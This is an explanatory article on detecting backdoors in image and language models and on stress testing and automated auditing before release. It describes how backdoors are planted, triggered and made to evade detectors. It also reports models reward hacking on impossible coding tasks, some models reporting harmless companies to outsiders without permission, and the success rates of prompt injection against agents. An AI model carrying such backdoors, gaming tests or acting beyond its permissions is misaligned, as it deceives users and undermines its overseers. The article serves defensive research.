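Trigger inversion means working backwards from a model to an input that activates its backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) showed how to do this for image classifiers by treating a backdoor as a shortcut to a particular label. Getting a clean classifier to label every picture a speed limit sign would require repainting a large part of each picture, but a small sticker is enough if the classifier has a backdoor for that label.

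The defender needs the model and some correctly labeled images. For each class, software searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier put any image in that class. The patch consists of a color pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern covers, from 0 to 1:

patched image = (1 − m) × image + m × Δ

The software adjusts m and Δ to minimize

loss(class, patched images) + λ × |m|

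The loss is low when the classifier puts the patched images in the chosen class. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. The weight λ controls how strongly the search favors small patches, and the software adjusts it so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

Once every class has a patch, the defender looks for one that is abnormally small:

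anomaly index = |size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median of the sizes' distances from their median, and the constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. A class is suspicious if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. In the invented example below, the median size is 60 and the MAD is 6, so the formula divides each distance by about 8.9.

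| Class | Smallest patch (pixels) | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Yield | 66 | 6 | 0.7 |
| No entry | 52 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Speed limit | 12 | 48 | 5.4 |
| Keep right | 58 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Roundabout | 70 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Road works | 63 | 3 | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, and all of their clean counterparts stayed below 2. In four of the six, the method flagged only the class the attacker had chosen. In a face recognizer with 1,283 classes, it also flagged 23 classes the attacker had not chosen.

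The recovered patch works like the attacker's trigger but may not look like it. In the digit classifier, the original trigger covered 16 pixels and the recovered one covered about 12, in the same place. In two of the face recognizers, the original triggers covered about 3,500 pixels, while the recovered patches covered 311 and 574 and appeared elsewhere in the image. All the recovered patches worked more than 97.5% of the time. A defender can therefore learn that a model has a backdoor, and which class it leads to, without learning what the attacker's trigger looks like.

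The search took 14.6 seconds per class for the recognizer with 1,283 classes, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping each search early and then finishing only the promising ones cut this to 1.3 hours. For the most complex models, a full search could take up to 17 days.

The method assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on images from every other class, and that most classes are clean. Finding a small patch also does not prove that anyone attacked the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research program TrojAI, found that models often develop similar weaknesses on their own, for example by learning to associate cows with grass.

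### Why text is harder

Image software can improve a patch through many tiny changes, such as making a pixel 1% brighter, but text can't be adjusted this gradually because one word has to be replaced with another. Gradients can still indicate which replacement might help, but only roughly, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and swapping a word is a large one.

There are also too many token combinations to try them all. Llama 3.1, a widely used open model, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 3.4 × 10²⁵ possible five-token sequences.

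Hidden triggers are also harder to find in language models because the output is open-ended. A defender can test every class on an image classifier's fixed list, but a language model can write anything, so a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wanted has no obvious target for the search.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew larger. But they say detecting triggers remains an unsolved problem for large language models, where the traditional methods take too much computation.

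### Looking for oddities in the weights

Weight analysis compares statistics about a model's weights, such as their average size and spread in each layer, with the same statistics for other models, so it doesn't require a search for inputs. Suppose the largest weight in the last layer averages 2.0 across 50 clean classifiers, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A suspect classifier with a value of 2.6 is six standard deviations above the average and is worth examining further. Some detectors learn which statistics matter from models labeled as clean or poisoned.

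This is fast because the model never has to run. According to Reese and colleagues, it works best on small models for which the defender has a set of reference models. On large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out statistically, and nobody is likely to train hundreds of 70-billion-parameter reference models.

Alarms from weight analysis are hard to confirm because the method does not give the defender a trigger to test. Weight analysis seems most useful as a quick first check on a large collection of small models.

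### Getting a model to repeat its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to narrow the search for triggers in language models. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and the backdoored ones that these Microsoft researchers studied had memorized the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner tries to extract those examples and find the trigger in them. It needs the model's weights but no training, and it has four steps.

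1. Draw out memorized text. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model often writes something close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how random the output is.
2. Find recurring fragments. The scanner removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and looks for strings of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer fragments and keeps those from the largest group.
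3. Rank the fragments. The scanner cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. Test the ten best candidates. The scanner compares the model's responses with and without each one, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The ranking in the third step uses a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts, in which the lowest score is the most suspicious:

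score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

- Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for a trigger, which backdoored models process almost separately.
- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger usually lowers the entropy because it commits the model to the planted behaviour.
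- Divergence is based on how probable the model's usual answer remains once the candidate is in the prompt. The less probable that answer becomes, the lower this term.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of those. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. The scanner missed a model when the trigger was not among the fragments or did not reach the final ten. In three families of models, it found 67% to 100% of the backdoors. BAIT, an older scanner that tries to reconstruct the planted output instead of the trigger, found 43% to 92% in the same families.

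The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner's best candidate looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful responses, and that a trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

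The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish a low false positive rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would clear all 13 about one time in 18. On a public hub with hundreds of thousands of models, most of them clean, a 20% rate would produce tens of thousands of false alarms, compared with hundreds at 0.1%. Each false alarm is fairly easy to investigate, since a person can read the candidate trigger and try it.

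A bigger concern is that when Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned models themselves, they poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among millions of clean ones would probably be much less likely to repeat them. The last step also requires some idea of what the backdoor does. The researchers used one test for repeated output and another for insecure code, and other behaviours would need their own tests.

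In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) later tried the idea behind the first step on a different kind of backdoor. Their model quotes the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to Harry Potter, and it was a question about how the fourth book got its title, which would not have set off the backdoor.

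This test used plain sampling, with one setting and at most 30 tokens per sample, so it does not show how well the full scanner would have worked. The scanner would probably have had difficulty too, because only about 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and the trigger is an attitude that users can express in many ways, so there is no fixed string to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their conclusions to fixed triggers.

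### Trying one token at a time

If the trigger is a single token, the defender can try every token in the vocabulary. In July 2026, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues) tested this on about 800 backdoored models, built from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and speaking badly of one named person. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy of the model.

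The researchers tested about 24,000 random tokens along with the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. Across 28 combinations of model and attack, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. For example, it made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests 97% of the time, more than any other candidate.

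A real defender would have a harder time than the researchers, who had put the trigger in the pool themselves and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A random pool of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would contain any given token less than a fifth of the time. Trying the entire vocabulary at both the start and the end of the prompt would take about ten times as much work, which is still feasible.

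Longer triggers are a different matter. With V candidate words, k words in the trigger and n test prompts, a complete sweep requires

V^k × n

responses. The table uses ToxScreen's numbers and assumes that the defender's computers produce 1,000 responses per second.

| Words in the trigger | Candidates | Responses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 1 hour |
| 2 | 576 million | 86 billion | 2.7 years |
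| 3 | 14 trillion | 2 quadrillion | 66,000 years |

The defender could shorten the two-word sweep by trying each pair on a single prompt, which would take about a week, and then testing only the successful pairs on more prompts. The search would be easier still if the backdoor responded to part of its trigger, because one of the two words might be enough to reveal it. Neither would help much in finding a trigger of five unrelated words that works only as a whole.

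Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger, and none ever found it. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training without using a backdoor. This makes sense, because a gradient search moves toward any input that improves its score, and a typical model has many jailbreaks but perhaps only one planted trigger.

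### Telling a trigger from an ordinary weakness

Jailbreaks also make it harder for the token sweep to identify the trigger. In one of the 8-billion-parameter models, the median non-trigger candidate still produced the harmful behaviour 53% of the time. In a 4-billion-parameter safety classifier, 97% of random candidates changed the label from unsafe to safe, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger from other candidates. In two other settings, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the sweep finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, which seems a little too strong given these results.

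They found a way to separate many of the jailbreaks from the triggers. When a model refuses a request, its activations h shift in a characteristic direction d, so the strength of the refusal is

B = h · d

B depends on both the model's weights θ and the input x. The researchers measure how strongly the two interact, using a mixed second derivative:

M = ∂²B ÷ ∂θ∂x

This is a large table, and they reduce it to its largest singular value σ, which says how much the most effective small change to the input can alter the influence of the weights on the refusal. They call this approach curvature-based because second derivatives describe how a surface bends. For each candidate they compute

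ρ = σ with the candidate ÷ σ without it

σ is large when the model refuses. A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ drops, while most jailbreaks reduce it much less. Suppose σ is 50 for a harmful request alone, 46 when a jailbreak token follows the request, and 10 when the trigger does. Then ρ is 46/50 = 0.92 for the jailbreak and 10/50 = 0.20 for the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues kept only candidates that worked at least 30% of the time and had a ρ of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the successful candidates that were not triggers and kept nearly all of the triggers. The result is promising, but their plot shows the planted triggers as one average per model size, which could hide individual failures. They also give the cut-off for ρ as 0.70 in their method and 0.80 in their results, so a defender would be wise to choose it by first testing models with known backdoors.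 The measure also requires the defender to know which behaviour to look for, since d differs between refusals and negative answers.

When a trigger is a topic, related topics can also activate it. One model learned to comply with harmful requests that mentioned Joe Biden, but phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked up to 97% of the time, with ρ between 0.14 and 0.22. A defender looking for topic triggers could therefore test one example from each of many categories instead of every possible name.

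A model that almost any token can jailbreak is suspicious even if the defender never finds a trigger, though careless safety training could also make a model this easy to jailbreak. Another possible sign is a shift in the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Planting a backdoor shifted this score by up to 10%, while average scores across four benchmarks hardly changed. However, Hughes and colleagues measured the shift against a clean model fine-tuned on similar data, and the defender in their scenario has no such model.

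### Probes that recognize a known trigger

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and decides whether a backdoor is active. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Suppose a probe has learned w = (2, −1) and b = −3. A triggered request with activations (4, 1) scores 4, while an ordinary request with activations (1, 2) scores −3. The probe flags any score above zero, so it flags only the triggered request. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2024 work by Anthropic researchers, who found that simple probes of this kind could accurately tell a backdoored model's normal behaviour from its planted behaviour.

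In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what such signals mean, using models with a harmless backdoor that makes them switch from English to French or German after a phrase of three invented Latin-sounding words. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests.

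A feature that detects a trigger very well may be useless for removing the backdoor. In one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature for each language recognized its trigger with an F1 score of 0.946. Artificially turning on a French feature made the model continue up to 95% of ordinary English prompts in French, but turning on the best German feature made it continue only 7% in German. Switching off the selected features reduced French responses to triggered prompts by 38 percentage points and German responses by only 2.

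Antoun and colleagues could choose these features only because they knew the trigger and had written prompts containing it. An ordinary probe has the same limitation, since it learns w from examples of the active backdoor. Even a probe trained on more general examples has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, when an attacker may supply the trigger, than to searching it beforehand.

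Other researchers have tried to find an unknown trigger by starting from a known behaviour. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's activations that would produce the planted behaviour, then interpreted those changes to work out the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The method worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. A defender can check the answer by entering the stated trigger and seeing whether it works.

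### Comparing the suspect with a clean copy

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that requires no knowledge of either the trigger or the behaviour. They start with a public model that they assume is clean, preferably one from the same family as the suspect. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few if any of these prompts contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The researchers then give both models new prompts and look for those on which they still differ:

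score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

If the suspect's activations in one layer are (3, 4) and the copy's are (4, 3), their cosine similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, so this layer adds 0.04 to the score.

Some results in the table are z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a result is above the average for harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not activate the behaviour.

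| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Drops its safety rules after a secret string | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Repeats a hostile sentence after a fixed word | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Favors redistribution when a federal official asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

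Prompts related to the trigger also stand out, which is more useful to a defender who doesn't know the trigger and so can't test it directly. The researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, write 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects, and they used the same groups for every suspect model. For the Voldemort model, a group about Harry Potter had a z-score of about 6, even though none of its prompts would have set off the backdoor. An auditor who saw that group at the top of the list would know to search for triggers related to Harry Potter.

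This works less well when the trigger is a secret string, which has no related subjects. In the two models with such strings, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and other crimes. An auditor could conclude that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but could not recover the string. Even that conclusion needs care, because two models trained separately often refuse in different ways.

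The method ranks the groups for every model, including clean ones, and about 26 of the 518 groups will always be in the top 5%, so the auditor has to judge whether the highest-ranked groups have something in common. A few of the groups were deliberately close to a trigger, which made the test easier than a search through random user prompts would be.

The results depend heavily on the choice of clean model. For two backdoors in a Qwen model, replacing a clean Qwen with a Llama lowered the z-scores of trigger prompts from about 8 to about 4 for one backdoor and from about 10 to about 3 for the other, and relevant groups largely disappeared from the top ten. All of the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each audit requires fine-tuning a whole model, so larger suspect models take more compute to audit.

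Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Voldemort backdoor to evade their method. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, but the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but a backdoor that works half the time is still dangerous. When Hughes and colleagues tried a similar way to conceal backdoors, it nearly disabled those that suppress refusals, but those that make answers negative still worked about 68% of the time on average. That average leaves out the largest models they tried, which stopped working properly. They did not report whether a detector would have caught the backdoors that survived.

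### When the trigger is a whole task

Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase. A model might insert the same brand name into every short poem it writes but behave normally on all other tasks. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for this kind of behavior by comparing a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. The method needs only the two models' outputs and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so it also works when the weights are secret.

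They give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same text for each of 141 tasks, such as writing verse or dialogue, and measure how much the models' predictions for the next token differ. They keep the three tasks with the largest differences. Since harmless fine-tuning also changes predictions, they then collect responses from both models on these tasks and look for phrases of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the base model's. If the fine-tuned model mentions herons in 70 of 100 poems and the base model never does, the score is 0.70. They flag any model that scores at least 0.60.

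Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They report few false positives on clean models, and they were more likely to detect attacks that worked more often. But a model that inserts a false statement into 30% of its answers on some task would score about 0.30, which is below the detection threshold, and pass, though it could still mislead many people.

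The phrase search is also less suited to an attack that varies its wording, such as one that names a different bird in each poem, because every phrase may then fall below 60%. The search also requires the defender to include the poisoned task in the list. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer support or medical notes should add its own tasks to any general list, since its users will depend on them.

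## Stress testing: how a model is tried for weaknesses before release

A stress test runs a model under unusual, difficult or hostile conditions to find where it fails. An ordinary benchmark measures average performance on a fixed set of questions, often drawn from the same source as the training data. A good average can hide serious failures because two models with the same score may have learned different things.

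D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace many such failures to underspecification, which means that several different solutions do equally well on the training data and the ordinary test. They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The values β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.25 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.2, so they fit the early case counts equally well, and more accurate scoring on those counts would not tell them apart. But at the peak, 15% of the population is infected at once with the first pair of values and 48% with the second.

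A poisoned model is an extreme case of this, since its ordinary scores can match a clean model's while it behaves completely differently on triggered inputs. To catch a difference that the benchmark misses, the tester first writes down a requirement for the model, such as "accuracy does not fall below 85% for any skin type". D'Amour and colleagues call this a contract. The tester then picks inputs that could reveal a violation.

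### Subgroups, new conditions and matched pairs

D'Amour and colleagues describe three designs for stress tests. In each case, they trained several models that differed only in small, arbitrary ways, usually in the random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training). They also checked that the models scored nearly the same on ordinary tests.

A subgroup test splits the test set and scores each part separately. Here is an invented example with two classifiers of skin conditions.

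| Photographs | Number | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 800 | 720 (90%) | 752 (94%) |
| Darker skin | 200 | 180 (90%) | 148 (74%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

A benchmark that reports only the last row would rate them as equals. D'Amour and colleagues ran this test on ten real skin classifiers and found that the models' accuracy varied more on some skin types than it did overall. The variation was probably more than chance for one skin type with 798 images, but chance could explain it for another with 437. Subgroups are often small, so a tester needs to check how much of a gap is due to chance.

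A shifted test changes the conditions for the whole test set, for example by using a different camera or adding blur. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger one. They tested both on ordinary photographs, heavily corrupted versions, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

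| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The drop in accuracy is large, but the spread between copies matters more here. A ResNet-50 two standard deviations above the average would get about 24.5% of the pixelated images right, while one two standard deviations below would get about 14.9%. A tester could hardly tell which was which from their ordinary scores.

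A paired test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. One of the tested language models scored how similar two sentences are in meaning, and the researchers computed

gap = similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking")

If the two similarities are 0.62 and 0.70, the gap is −0.08, so the model associates doctors with men. The researchers repeated this for many professions and calculated how strongly the gaps correlated with the share of women working in each. Across 100 versions of the model, this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. All the versions did about equally well on the ordinary task, where their scores' correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. Some versions had learned to rely on the stereotype much more than others, although doing well on the ordinary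 task didn't require it.

Paired tests are also well suited to confirming a suspected trigger, such as "Quartz ledger", because the tester can send the same request with and without the trigger.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to the method that produced it. A developer who retrains a model, even on the same data, therefore has to run the tests again.

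### Searching for the most damaging small change

The tester can also have software search for the worst case. For an image x with correct label y, the search looks for the change δ that solves

maximize L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every color value i

where L is the classifier's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The limit ε keeps the change small. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the standard limit for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, is 8/255. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, each color value can move by at most 8, which a person would hardly notice. A typical search has five steps.

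1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every color value.
3. Move each value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved further than ε.
5. Repeat the last three steps dozens of times, and record a failure if the classifier gets the changed image wrong.

Random noise is a poor substitute for this search. Suppose a simple classifier adds up the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of equal size. If each value moves up or down by 8 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically changes by about √3,072 ≈ 55 times the effect of one value. If every value moves by 8 in the harmful direction, the total changes by 3,072 times that effect, about 55 times as much as with typical noise of the same strength.

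The result is a robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still gets right after the search. This is an upper limit, since a better search might find more failures. Some defences make gradients uninformative without removing the weakness, so a search that relies on gradients stops too early. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning, was designed to reduce this problem, and one of its attacks uses no gradients. When its developers used it to retest more than 50 defended models, most had robust accuracies more than 10 percentage points lower than published.

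RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank models. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 category, the newest from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a model by Bartoldson and colleagues as the top-ranked. Even on this small, much-studied dataset, that model classifies only about 74% of images correctly after the attacks, compared with about 94% of ordinary images.

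Small differences between published scores may come from the test rather than the model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and left out one of AutoAttack's four methods to save computation, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Robustness to one kind of change is also weak evidence of robustness to others. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark of 16 models under nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing.

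A model with high robust accuracy can still have a backdoor. Tran and colleagues used a single colored pixel as a trigger. It changes one spot by far more than the limit of 8, so a search restricted to faint changes would never include it.

### People in the attacker's role

Red teaming is stress testing in which people or other models play the attacker. A human red team usually starts with a list of harms to look for, such as leaked passwords or advice on making weapons. The testers try different approaches and adapt to the model's answers, then other staff repeat the successful attempts to see how reliably they work. Human testers can also notice odd behaviour that isn't on the list, such as recommending the same unknown company in unrelated conversations.

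*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist et al., 2026) notes that expert red teaming is expensive and hard to scale. Twenty experts who each hold ten conversations an hour would complete 8,000 in a 40-hour week, a tiny fraction of the number a popular model handles in a day.

Developers also look for attackers outside the company. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. One from Anthropic covers outside red teams, a live bug bounty that pays people for finding ways to break the model, and adaptive attackers, who change their approach after each failure. A fixed list of known attacks gets easier to pass as developers train against it, so adaptive attackers help show whether a model can also resist attacks that aren't on the list.

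### Audits run by other models

In automated auditing, one model attacks the model being tested and another grades the results. Petri, which Anthropic released as free software in October 2025, is a widely used example. An audit has five steps.

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test, such as an office assistant that comes across evidence of fraud.
2. A model called the auditor plans the scenario and writes whatever it needs, including the user's messages, the system prompt (the standing instructions to the tested model) and imitation tools.
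3. The tested model, called the target, responds. If it tries to open a file, the auditor makes up the contents.
4. The auditor reads the response and decides what to do next. It can continue, or roll the conversation back and try another approach.
5. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of a list of behaviours, such as deception or flattery. People then read the most worrying transcripts.

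The first release included results for 14 models on 111 seed instructions. Anthropic called the results "very provisional", partly because 111 scenarios are too few to cover many unusual cases.

Researchers can combine the loop with a paired design, in which they remove one feature of the scenario at a time. Anthropic did this to study when models report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Models reported wrongdoing much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act. Some tried to report companies even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that these models were following a familiar kind of story more than weighing the harm.

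Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. Two auditors ran each one, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored every transcript, for 1,086 overall scores. Petri 2.0 also included a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible actions. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic gave the project to an independent nonprofit and released Petri 3.0. Anthropic says the move should help outsiders see the results as neutral, which matters because it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri 3.0 connects to Bloom, a tool that examines one behaviour in depth, while Petri covers many.

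Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 behaviours for the judge to score and says that a full run typically takes a few hours. The auditor usually accounts for most of the cost because it rereads the conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the auditor reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 30,000 = 465,000 tokens in a 30-turn audit. For 181 audits, that is about 84 million tokens, or about $250 at an assumed $3 per million. Stopping at 15 turns would cut the reading by about three quarters but would miss failures that take longer to develop. Generating text and running the target and judge add to the bill, while reusing stored computation can lower it.

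### How far to trust an audit score

The choice of auditor can matter as much as the choice of target. Slater and colleagues measured reward hacking, which in their tests meant using improper workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. They gave some auditors either a real codebase or transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. The table shows average scores for one target, Grok 4.5, across 20 audits in each setting. Higher scores mean more reward hacking.

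| Auditor | No extra material | Real codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |

The same model looks almost harmless in one test setup and thoroughly dishonest in another. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the increase in measured dishonesty, so the transcripts probably explain little of it. When Slater and colleagues tested the same behaviour with different scenarios, the increase disappeared when their own judges scored the results. They advise testers to try several auditors before relying on any one setup.

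Judges also disagree with each other. Slater and colleagues used three judges, whose agreement on behaviour scores was between 0.63 and 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement is better on clear-cut questions. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with research misconduct, reports that two judges made the same decision on 96.3% of answers. For covert requests, this fell to 92.4%. Three people also labeled 1,000 of the answers, and they agreed least with each other and with the judges on the covert requests.

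The best way to find out how often a judge is wrong is to compare its scores with human labels. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, labelled 65 transcripts by hand and found that a judge matched the human labels better when it scored one behaviour at a time rather than all at once. This takes more computation because the judge has to read each transcript again for every behaviour.

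As with filters for rare poison, most of a judge's flags can be false alarms. If 5 of 1,000 transcripts contain a real failure, a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% will flag four or five of them and about 20 harmless transcripts. The share of transcripts flagged, 2.4%, is almost five times the true failure rate of 0.5%, so people need to check the flagged transcripts before publishing a failure rate.

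An audit can also fail before the judge sees it, for example if the auditor gets stuck in a loop or refuses its role. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises testers to discard or repeat these audits, because a low score may only mean that the auditor never created the situation being tested. It also recommends keeping the scoring rules fixed and comparing models' scores, since the differences are more reliable than the absolute scores.

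A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers therefore try to make audits resemble real use, and they measure success with a realism win rate. A model compares an audit transcript with a real one and picks the more realistic, so audits indistinguishable from real use would win half the time. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports that giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests of reward hacking.

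The changes Kissane and colleagues made did not significantly alter how often the targets cheated, whereas Slater and colleagues saw less cheating when the auditor had a codebase. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement. When Slater and colleagues reran Kissane and colleagues' scenarios, cheating clearly fell in three of four combinations of auditor and target on a 10-point scale, but did not fall significantly on the original yes-or-no scale.

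Ahlqvist and colleagues tested whether a larger budget is better spent on realism or on more attempts. In one method, the auditor drafts several versions of each action and revises them using criticism from a copy of the target. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the realism win rate from 10% to 26%. In the other, the auditor gets 235 turns instead of 30, at a similar cost, and can explore several branches of the conversation. The longer audits found more concerning behaviour, but their transcripts were less realistic. A developer should therefore probably spend the budget on more attempts to find as many failures as possible, or on realism to predict behaviour in normal use.

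### Testing agents that use tools

An agent can read web pages, edit files and run commands, so testers have to look at what it does as well as what it writes. They usually put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes cause no harm. One common test is for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. This is often easier to score than a conversation because the test software records whether the agent carried out the hidden instruction, for example by sending a file or running a command.

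Results depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

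If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would pass 99% by the 25th attempt. The actual rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. A single average doesn't show this variation, so developers should report results for each scenario and for several numbers of attempts.

Later models did better. The Decoder reports that prompt injection failed against Claude Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios in its system card. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But a model that improves on one test may not improve on another. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an outside prompt injection benchmark, but in an automated audit it did slightly worse than an earlier model on overall misaligned behaviour.

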